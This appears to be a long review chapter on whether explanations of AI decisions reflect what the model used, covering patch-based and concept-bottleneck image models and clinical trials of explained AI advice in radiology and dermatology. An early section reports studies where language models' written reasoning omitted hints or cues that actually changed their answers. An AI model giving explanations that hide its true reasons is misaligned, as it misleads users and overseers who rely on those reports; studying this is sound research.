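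The other findings are less certain. No software could reliably add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else, so there was no similar check for most features. Several things usually changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. How often the dermatologists noticed a difference also does not measure its cue weight, because a change that is hard to see can have a large effect. The dermatologists also had to find words for every change they described, though the generators could change things that have no name. This kind of audit is a good way to learn what a classifier tends to use. For a single patient, it shows one set of changes that would have altered the answer, and there may be others.

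### When a model gives its reasons in words

Language models can state their reasons in sentences, which can express relations that a map can't, such as "the two halves differ". But a written reason can still name something that didn't affect the model's decision, or leave out something that did.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a way to check the reasons in a model's explanation. Researchers rewrite the question to change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning, then see whether the answer changes as that reasoning implied.

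*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also uses altered questions, and finds that models' explanations help an observer predict their answers. But some explanations were highly misleading. For each feature of a question, the paper compares how often explanations were highly misleading when the feature changed and when it stayed the same. This comparison could warn users about the features that a model describes badly. Most of the misleading explanations remained even when the models answered the same question consistently, and an observer who knew a model's usual answers could have predicted its answers much better than one who relied on its explanations.

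*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 cases in which a model gave different answers to the same item under different conditions. On average, the reasoning given for the two answers was 96% as similar as when the answer had stayed the same. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar. This suggests that the reasoning often didn't mention whatever had changed the answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two long arguments can differ in one decisive sentence and still be very similar overall.

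Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. The study removes the features that are active both when the model writes its reasoning and when it answers directly, then measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Few of these features merely stood for an answer letter such as A or B, so such features don't seem to explain the effect. A large fall shows that the answer depends on something that is also active during the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning describes it correctly.

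Tests for omitted reasons began earlier, in 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in a multiple-choice test. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The result closely resembles that of Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models also frequently used a hint in the question without mentioning it.

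*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests from 2023, in which Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning to see if the answer changed, and also asked for an answer with no reasoning. If the answer was the same either way, the model may not have needed the reasoning. Results varied between models and tasks. Later work helps explain why. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports 2025 findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't get the answer without it, and a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

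This matters most for judgements that resemble a radiologist's first impression. A model probably needs the steps it writes down when it multiplies large numbers, but a model that can classify a picture in a single pass doesn't need to write anything, so a reason it adds afterwards may not have contributed to its answer. These tests used written questions, not images, so they don't show how often a model that describes a mammogram names a spot that didn't affect its answer.

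## What it costs a model to decide by local features

An engineer can guarantee that a model's explanations are faithful by building it so that it can use only the features it will cite. Any extra errors compared with an unrestricted model show how much the restriction reduces accuracy. Radiologists can't be restricted this way in an experiment, because they see the whole mammogram whatever the form asks them to report.

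### Scoring a picture patch by patch

The best-known models of this kind are BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. A BagNet runs the same network on every small square patch of a picture and gives each patch a score for every category. It then averages the scores:

total score for a category = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

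where s₁ to s_N are the scores of the N patches for that category. The category with the highest total is the answer.

Each patch therefore contributes exactly its own score divided by N. A heatmap of these scores shows completely how the evidence added up, whereas an attribution map of an ordinary network is usually an estimate. The heatmap doesn't show how the network turned the pixels of one patch into a score, but the highest-scoring patches often make that fairly clear. For example, the BagNets recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people are often photographed holding the fish up.

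Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6% of the picture, the model had the right category among its top five guesses 80.5% of the time. With patches 33 pixels wide, or about 2% of the picture, it did so 87.6% of the time. VGG-16, a popular network without the patch limit, reached 90.1%.

The accuracy gap is wider when only the first answer counts. *PatchGuard* (2020), a study of defending image classifiers against tampering, reports 56.5% accuracy for the 17-pixel BagNet and 76.1% for ResNet-50, the ordinary network on which BagNets are based.

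| Model | Widest area that can affect one score | Correct, ten categories | Errors per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 9 × 9 pixels | 92.5% | 75 |
| BagNet | 17 × 17 pixels | 95.9% | 41 |
| BagNet | 33 × 33 pixels | 97.2% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | The whole picture | 99.6% | 4 |

The loss looks small in percentage points, but even the best BagNet makes seven times as many errors as ResNet-50.

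BagNets do as well as they do partly because everyday photographs are full of local clues. Ordinary networks seem to rely on these clues too, and a network that makes little use of global features loses little accuracy without them. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures so that they kept their local textures but lost their overall shapes. VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of them correctly, while people found many of them much harder to recognise. In ResNet-50 and other deeper networks, distant parts of a picture affected each other's contributions more than in VGG-16.

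The model can lose much more accuracy when the answer depends on a relation between parts of the picture. In the earlier example, the model should output 1 when exactly one half of a picture is bright. Suppose that no patch crosses the middle. Let the left half add L₀ to the total when it is dark and L₁ when it is bright, and let the right half add R₀ or R₁. The two pictures with different halves have totals of L₁ + R₀ and L₀ + R₁, and the two with matching halves have totals of L₀ + R₀ and L₁ + R₁. Both pairs of totals add up to the same amount, so the pictures with different halves can't both have higher totals than both of the others. The model will therefore get at least one of the four pictures wrong, however long the engineer trains it.

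### What later designs recovered

Most image networks built since then are transformers, which also divide a picture into patches but let the patches exchange information at every layer. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) blocked most of this exchange, so that the final score is a sum of contributions from separate patches. Their model's top answer on ImageNet was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 83.6% for an unrestricted transformer. On five collections of birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and pets, its accuracy was 5.5 to 7.2 percentage points lower.

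Part of that accuracy came from averaging neighbouring patches together in the deeper layers, and without this step it was 71.5%. In a smaller version, replacing the averaging with a more powerful way of combining neighbours raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but it also mixed the patches' information, which made their contributions harder to separate. Jeanneret and colleagues acknowledge that some interaction remains even in the stricter versions. Each patch's weight depends on the other patches, so deleting one can change what the rest contribute, which in a BagNet can happen only if the patches overlap.

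Another family of models, B-cos networks, loses much less accuracy because it doesn't restrict the network to local features at all. According to *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), its versions of standard convolutional networks were between 0.2 and 2.0 points less accurate than the originals after the usual amount of training. For each picture x, the whole network amounts to a single multiplication,

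output = W(x) · x

so every pixel has an exact contribution, and the contributions add up to the output. But the weights W(x) themselves depend on the whole picture. For instance, a model that outputs the difference in brightness between two halves can give the brighter half a weight of 1 and the darker half a weight of −1. If the left half has a brightness of 1 and the right half 0, their contributions are exactly 1 and 0. The heatmap would credit the left half alone, although the model had compared the two.

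In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted existing networks to this design by training them further. This took much less training than starting from scratch and often produced more accurate networks. Such a network suits someone who wants an exact sum, but its accuracy can't show how well local features would do on their own. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with a similar limitation. Its score for each diagnosis is an exact sum over patches, but the network has already mixed information between the patches, so the sum maps back onto the image only approximately.

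Using small patches may barely reduce a model's accuracy when the signs of disease are themselves small. *This actually looks like that* (2024) reports that a model based on 33-pixel patches was about as good as standard networks at detecting drusen, small deposits under the retina. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) reports that a model whose patches exchange information was better than a plain BagNet at both classifying retinal photographs and locating the disease. A version that drew on larger areas did better still at grading the severity of macular degeneration.

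### Naming the features first

A doctor would usually prefer a reason such as "the edge is irregular" to a bright square on a heatmap, which only marks a place. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, give reasons of this kind. One part of the model estimates whether each named feature, or concept, is present, and a second part predicts the label from these estimates alone. Concepts can be local or global, so a list for mammograms could include a global one such as asymmetry.

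Leaving something important out of the list often doesn't cause the expected increase in the model's errors, because the estimates can carry information unrelated to the concepts they are supposed to represent. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose that half of all lesions have irregular edges, half lie in tissue with an abnormal texture, and the two are unrelated. A lesion is cancerous if it has both features and harmless otherwise. The model's only concept is "irregular edge". A model that used only whether the edge was irregular could classify at most 75% of lesions correctly, because half of those with irregular edges are harmless. But suppose the first part outputs 0.95 for an irregular edge in abnormal tissue, 0.75 for one in normal tissue and 0.05 for a smooth edge. If anything above 0.5 counts as irregular, every estimate of the edge is correct. The second part can then classify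 every lesion correctly by calling it cancerous only when the estimate is above 0.9.

The explanation for a cancer would be that the edge is irregular, with 95% confidence. The edge is irregular and did matter, but the texture distinguished this lesion from a harmless one. The model is as accurate as one without a bottleneck, but its explanation is as incomplete as that of an expert who judges by the whole and then names a detail. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) makes the general point that nobody can read an estimate as the probability that the concept is present once it carries other information.

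One way to measure leakage is to compare how much information the estimate and the concept itself each give about the label. In the example, the edge gives about 0.31 bits of information about cancer and the estimate gives 0.81, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a score and adds a second score for how much the estimates reveal about one another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) starts with the concepts least related to the label and checks whether the model's estimates of them predict the label better than their true values do.

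*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes extreme leakage, where a model predicts the label accurately from concepts that are uninformative or even empty. Engineers can reduce leakage by rounding each estimate to yes or no before the second part uses it, which would bring the lesion model back down to 75% accuracy. Other designs use more than a single number to describe each concept, to recover the lost accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that these tend to leak more.

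A low leakage score doesn't prove fidelity either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

Some researchers think leakage is acceptable, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) suggests. If no list of concepts is complete, a model without leakage must be less accurate than it could be, and a hospital may reasonably prefer correct diagnoses to complete explanations. But it would be better to send the extra information through a separate, labelled channel, so that a doctor could see how much of a decision came from the named features and how much from other information.

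### A left-right comparison in a cancer-risk model

Mirai is a network that uses mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. It extracts features from four images, two of each breast, and combines the features in a transformer that is hard to interpret. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tested it on examinations in which one breast was a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the images contained lesions that needed attention, so it evidently depended on differences between the breasts.

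They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's first stage but replaces the transformer with a comparison of the left and right breasts. At each location, it measures how much their features differ. For each of the two viewing angles, it finds the window, covering 1/25 of the image, with the largest difference, and it averages the two results. They tested both models on the same patients, 16,314 for one-year risk and 5,419 for five-year risk.

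| Years ahead | AUC, Mirai | AUC, AsymMirai | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The simpler model keeps most of the accuracy, but all the differences in the table are statistically significant, and at five years the equivalent d′ falls by about a quarter, from 0.78 to 0.58. A correlation of 0.7 means that the two sets of scores share only about half of their variation. AsymMirai's window faithfully explains AsymMirai's own score, but it is a poor guide to why Mirai gave a particular woman a high score. Donnelly and colleagues accept that Mirai also uses other evidence.

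The window makes some mistakes easy to spot. AsymMirai predicted a moderate risk in one case because a breast implant was visible in one image but not in its counterpart, and a high risk in another because the breast was badly positioned. A radiologist who saw the window could discount these scores, whereas Mirai gives only a number.

AsymMirai also did unusually well, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, when its window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next. But that result is based on 183 patients, few of whom developed cancer, and the researchers chose the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after looking at the results.

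Asymmetry between the breasts is a global feature, but most of AsymMirai's accuracy comes from comparing two small, matching areas. Radiologists could therefore mark the location of some global features, if the form let them circle a pair of areas. This probably isn't true of everything they notice at a glance, since they could still detect abnormality when Evans and colleagues paired breasts from different women.

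### When a language model reasons before it answers

BagNets and concept bottlenecks require a new or altered model. An engineer can instead ask an unmodified language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. This often makes models more accurate, especially in mathematics. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for exceptions by choosing six tasks on which psychologists had found that thinking in words or deliberating makes people do worse.

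In the first task, a model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. In the second, it saw a face and had to find the same person among five others, who all fitted the same description of hair, eyes, age and so on. In the third, it learned the categories of ten vehicles over repeated rounds. One feature predicted the category of eight of the ten, but only the licence plate identified them all.

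The other three tasks were to spot a logical contradiction, to estimate how high to fill an empty glass so that its water would reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in another glass, and to choose the best of four flats from a long list of their features. Three models did all six tasks, and the table shows two of those models.

| Task | GPT-4o, without and with reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, without and with reasoning |
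|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules (chance 50%) | 87.5%, 64.4% | 70.7%, 62.7% |
| Faces (chance 20%) | 64.0%, 51.2% | 44.0%, 29.6% |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 rounds, 12.5 rounds | 2.4 rounds, 5.5 rounds |
| Contradictions, largest set (chance 50%) | 53.2%, 93.9% | 62.7%, 58.8% |
| Tilting glasses | 38%, 40% | 42%, 38% |
| Flats, hardest choices | 47%, 45% | 35%, 50% |

Reasoning consistently did harm only in the first three tasks, and even there the size of the harm varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost nothing on the hidden rules and only 3 points on faces, from 97.8% to 94.8%, though its error rate on faces more than doubled. The largest loss that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points on the hidden rules, comes from comparing o1-preview, which always reasons, with GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

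Liu and colleagues suggest three reasons why the other tasks came out differently. Models know more formal logic than the people in the original experiment. Models also probably lack the sense of movement that helps people imagine tilting a glass. Finally, they can reread a long list of features that a person would have to remember.

The face task bears most directly on verbal overshadowing. The models had all the pictures available while they reasoned, so a faulty description couldn't simply replace a fading memory. Accuracy still fell in all six models, although two were already below chance and the fall in one of those two was not statistically significant. It also fell in an easier version where the faces didn't all have to fit the same description.

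The vehicle task is closer to what Hegdé and Bart worried about. With reasoning, GPT-4o stalled at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, the score the easily stated rule would give, even though earlier answers in its input contained every correct label. When Liu and colleagues firmly told the models to match licence plates, the models did as well with reasoning as without it. So the harm came from giving too much weight to one feature, and better instructions removed that harm. Novices benefited similarly when they learned to compare faces by ears instead of mouths.

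### Whether newer models still lose accuracy

In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning still harms performance on pictures. They used 14 models, including GPT-4.1, that can answer directly or with reasoning. On average, written reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on locating something in a picture, 4.8 on counting objects and 3.3 on questions that needed outside knowledge. It raised accuracy by 6.1 points in mathematics, 2.9 in science and 4.9 on questions about several pictures.

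The loss on locating things is particularly relevant because an expert who cites a local feature has to say where it is. Liu and colleagues found larger losses, of 11 to 14 points, on faces in three of their six models, perhaps because they had picked tasks likely to cause trouble. Training can also affect performance. Jin and colleagues compared models with versions trained specifically to reason. The open-source models gained little overall, but the one commercial model gained substantially on several reasoning tasks.

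They also found that the written reasoning of models trained to reason often included doubts about its own logic, most of all halfway through, but fewer and fewer doubts about what the picture showed. The models' attention shifted from the picture to the text they had already generated. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that attention to the picture also moved towards irrelevant regions when models reasoned, and that more attention to relevant regions correlated with correct answers. This resembles Schooler's account, in which describing a face changes how people look at it. But attention in a network isn't the same as human attention, and these correlations don't prove that the shift caused the errors.

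Results for recent models on written questions are also mixed. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that longer thinking helped with questions about what people mean but hurt on some questions about physics and ambiguous wording, where the first answer was sometimes right. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

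*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about other people's beliefs and found that long reasoning was associated with wrong answers. Limiting the length of the reasoning helped, which suggests that length was part of the problem and not just a sign of harder questions. Models also often worked backwards from the multiple-choice options to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reach an answer before matching it to an option. Experts who have to choose a reason from a list might also benefit from coming up with their own reason before matching it to the list.

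Together, these studies suggest that the harm persists in newer models but depends on the task. They don't show how large it is in the strongest current models, and most asked models for reasoning in general rather than for a local feature.

### How far the results apply to human experts

The main advantage of models is that an engineer can restore one to exactly the same state and give it the same picture with and without the demand. This wasn't possible in the mammography checklist study, because its radiologists always read the images unaided first. Researchers can also run a model on thousands of cases, enough to detect a loss of a few points that would be too small to detect in a study of a dozen radiologists.

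That advantage is clearest for language models, where only the instructions change. A BagNet, by contrast, is a new model that has only ever used patches, so it is more like a radiologist who trained on fragments of mammograms than one who now has to justify decisions made from whole images. Its accuracy indicates well how much information the local features contain, but it is weak evidence of what an experienced radiologist would do with them.

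Restoring the model also removes one of the most important effects seen in people, which is that explaining one decision can change later ones. Skilled golfers putted worse after describing a putt, and a radiologist who explains one case may read the next one differently. A language model that starts afresh on each question can't show this effect. An engineer could look for something similar by leaving earlier explanations in the model's input, but the result would depend on how the model uses text, which may have little in common with a person's habits of looking at images.

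Leakage may have a closer human counterpart in the mammography study, where the program relied on radiologists' ratings of named features. A radiologist who already suspected cancer from the whole image might have rated an edge as 8 instead of 6, so that the rating partly reflected the overall impression. Some of the checklist's success could then have come from evidence in the whole image rather than from the named features. Researchers could test this by having other radiologists rate the same edges in cropped images and checking how much of the program's accuracy remains.

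## What happens to experts' accuracy when a model shows them local features

Experts who have to name local features also increasingly receive them from software. For example, a diagnostic model suggests a diagnosis and marks the part of the image that supposedly shows it, and the doctor decides whether to agree. The doctor's accuracy then depends on both the advice and the mark, so a good trial compares the same advice with and without a mark, and includes some wrong advice.

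### Skin diagnoses with and without reasons

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 people with no medical background. The physicians saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each. The lay people had the easier task of telling melanomas from harmless moles. The model was right in about 79% of the physicians' cases and 83% of the lay people's.

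Some participants saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also got one of three explanations: a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the diagnosis, three similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or text that named features such as an irregular border. Some gave their own diagnosis, then saw the model's and could revise their answer. The rest saw the model's diagnosis first, answered, and then reconsidered with the model's diagnosis hidden.

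Xu and colleagues took one model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked a second model, GPT-4V, to write an explanation for it. GPT-4V is a language model that can process images. Its task resembled that of an expert who has to find local features to support a verdict already given. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the diagnostic model had called a harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match.

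Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The model's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was largest (25.8 points) for physicians who saw only the model's diagnosis and confidence, and smallest (17.7 points) for those who also read a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. But the 95% interval for the difference between these two groups runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

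When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because accuracy of 11.5% cannot fall far. Low accuracy also distorts the study's measure of deference, which counts participants as deferential if they were wrong on every case the model got wrong. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would still get both of two such cases wrong 78% of the time. A group of 320 medical students relied on the model more than the physicians did, which suggests that experience gives some protection, but less skilled people would also look more deferential on this measure.

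The lay people had much more accuracy to lose.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy, model right | Change in accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Adding heatmaps to the bare diagnosis made almost no difference. Written explanations made the advice more persuasive, whether or not it was right. If an explanation raises accuracy by g points when the model is right and lowers it by l points when the model is wrong, it raises overall accuracy only if the model is right more than l/(g + l) of the time. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would lower overall accuracy with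 a model that was right less than about 58% of the time.

In both groups, final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the model's diagnosis before or after making their own. But among physicians who read written explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the model's diagnosis came first. Xu and colleagues write only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias" in the abstract of the version *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, as listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*.

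### Boxes and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Earlier trials used doctors who were better at the task, so their accuracy could fall further. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites one by Prinster and colleagues (2024) as evidence that the form of an explanation matters. In that trial, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's. Prinster and colleagues call the boxes "local" and the comparison X-rays "global", but both explain a single case.

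When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw comparison pictures. A rough calculation from the number of readings gives a 95% interval of 4 to 11 points for this difference. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, with a rough interval from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a sizeable harm from boxes when the advice is wrong. It also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so the difference when the advice was right may have arisen because the comparison pictures lowered accuracy, not because the boxes raised it.

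Other comparisons of marked and unmarked advice give mixed results for radiologists. Morton's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors correct advice on chest X-rays. Marks on the image significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians. Radiologists' accuracy improved slightly but not significantly, though they became more confident. But *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that Senoner and colleagues (2024) found radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when a heatmap accompanied the advice. The heatmaps made them more likely to follow correct advice and overrule incorrect advice.

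Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps could keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians (physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants) descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause. They saw two patients without help, three with a normal model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

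| Help | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no heatmap | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Normal model, heatmap | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model's advice by 2.3 points, with an interval from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less. They may have helped somewhat, but they did not prevent the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is irrelevant, infer that the model is unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without the model's help.

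A newer study also found that physicians often accept wrong advice. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) showed physicians one right and one wrong diagnosis with each of several kinds of explanation. Across all the methods, half of the physicians trusted the wrong diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, and even the best method, a box with a written report, led to 32% wrong answers. But each method was tested on only two cases, so some methods may have had harder cases than others.

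### Dermatologists who saw named features

Two trials come closest to testing how local reasons affect specialists. Both used a model that names a feature and outlines where it is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained the model on dermatologists' annotations. They then had 116 clinicians tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations too.

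The clinicians' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw the model's diagnosis and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanations. The second increase was not significant. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own answers, their trust in the model, and their rate of agreement with it (by 2.4 points). When the model was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but the interval for the change (−1.2 to 10.9 points) includes zero.

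A second trial, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit. It used an improved model that showed only the explanation it was most confident in. Accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The benefit did not vary with experience, whereas in the first trial clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy had gained slightly more.

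In both trials the explanations always came last, and the dermatologists in the second trial judged the same 16 pictures each time. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or a second look, as in the mammography checklist study.

### Three ways a mark can change accuracy

A mark on an image can draw the doctor's attention to real evidence that they had overlooked or would have examined too briefly. It can make the advice more persuasive, even if the doctor learns nothing new from the mark. It can also keep the doctor from examining the rest of the image. These effects can occur together, but they can lead to different results.

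| What the mark does | Right advice | Wrong advice | A second abnormality outside the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws the eye to evidence | More accurate | Easier to reject if nothing is there | Little change |
| Makes advice persuasive | More accurate | Less accurate | Little change |
| Narrows attention | Little change, or less accurate if the evidence is spread out | Less accurate if the real evidence is elsewhere | Missed more often |

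Gaube and colleagues' trial used only right advice, so it can't show whether local features gave physicians better evidence or just made the advice more persuasive. The trial with boxes also included wrong advice, which allows a rough test. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ measures how well physicians tell good advice from bad. With comparison pictures, physicians were right in 85.3% of cases with right advice and wrong in 73.9% of cases with wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.41. With boxes, they were right in 92.8% of cases with right advice and wrong in 76.4% of cases with wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.74. If boxes had only made advice more persuasive, both rates would have risen but d′ would have stayed the same, and physicians would have been wrong in about 85% of cases with wrong advice.

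This suggests that the boxes also helped physicians evaluate the advice. However, the difference in d′ is only just significant, and the calculation assumes that everyone who answered a wrong-advice case incorrectly had followed the advice. Prinster and colleagues also found evidence of persuasion, because physicians who saw boxes agreed with the advice faster even when it was wrong. If the boxes had only made the advice easier to check, physicians should have rejected wrong advice faster.

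A cleaner design would give some doctors the diagnosis alone, some the mark alone, some both and some neither. A mark without a diagnosis still suggests that something is there, but the doctor has to decide what it is.

Narrowing is the effect closest to Hegdé and Bart's worry about global features, and these trials provide the least evidence about it. To detect it, researchers would need images with a second abnormality outside the marked region, or with a global sign such as asymmetry that contradicts the mark. Eye tracking would help if it recorded how much of the unmarked area doctors examined. In the 2025 trial by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists' eyes stopped more often when they had explanations (when they agreed with the model, 16.7 times per picture compared with 14.2 without explanations), but they may only have been reading the explanations. Each picture also showed a single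 lesion, so there was less to overlook than on a mammogram.

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) used a more suitable design outside medicine. People looked for faults with the help of a model and highlights, some of which were in the wrong place. The highlights made no difference on average, but their effect depended strongly on whether the model's output was correct.

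### Whether the explanation has to be true

An explanation can name a feature that is in the image and supports the diagnosis, yet be unfaithful to the model because the model didn't rely on that feature. Both the explanation's accuracy about the image and its faithfulness to the model can vary independently of whether the advice is right.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with a model's help. Some explanations were correct, and others were deliberately written not to fit the picture. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. In a similar experiment with styles of architecture, incorrect written explanations also made people worse at the task when they later did it alone. So it matters whether an explanation is true of the picture, but these experiments don't show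 whether it also matters that the model used the feature.

Two of the medical trials suggest that explanations can help people even when they don't reflect how the model decided. A box around a real tumour can help a radiologist see it, whatever features the model used. Prinster and colleagues simulated their model's advice and had three radiologists draw the boxes by hand, so the boxes could not explain a model's decision. Physicians still did better with them than with comparison pictures. In the other trial, lay people gained most from GPT-4V's written explanations when the advice was right, although a different model had made the diagnosis.

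Fidelity matters more when doctors use the explanation to judge whether to trust the model. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps gave clinicians a clue that the model was relying on the wrong features, which a more plausible heatmap would have hidden. A plausible heatmap can also mislead doctors about an individual diagnosis. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested two kinds of network and three explanation methods at three sites, and found that a heatmap's overlap with the region experts had marked was not evidence that the model's diagnosis was correct.

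Doctors may pay too little attention to fidelity even when they know how high it is. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students whether they would recommend invented models. Each explanation highlighted a medically sensible or irrelevant part of a chest X-ray and came with a very high or very low fidelity score. Doctors who could diagnose all the X-rays based their trust on whether the highlighted area made sense. Students who couldn't diagnose them tended to go by the fidelity score. When the students learned to tell male from female butterflies, they too went by whether the highlighted area made sense.

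The doctors were right to reject a model that, according to a faithful explanation, used an irrelevant part of the lung. But they were wrong to recommend models whose explanations looked sensible but had fidelity scores near zero. In practice, few doctors have access to these scores. Han and colleagues also measured trust rather than diagnostic accuracy. None of these studies varied fidelity alone and measured its effect on clinicians' accuracy.

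### From a model's marks to an expert's own

The benefits of these marks don't directly apply to experts who explain their own decisions. A model can point out a spot that a radiologist has missed, but radiologists can point only to what they have already seen, unless having to give a reason makes them look again. The effects on confidence may also differ. The explanations in Chanda and colleagues' 2024 trial made clinicians more confident, whereas people in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments became slightly less confident just after giving their own reasons. Narrowed attention is the effect most likely to occur in both cases, because searching for a spot they can name could keep experts from looking elsewhere, just as a model's box could. These trials didn't measure this effect.

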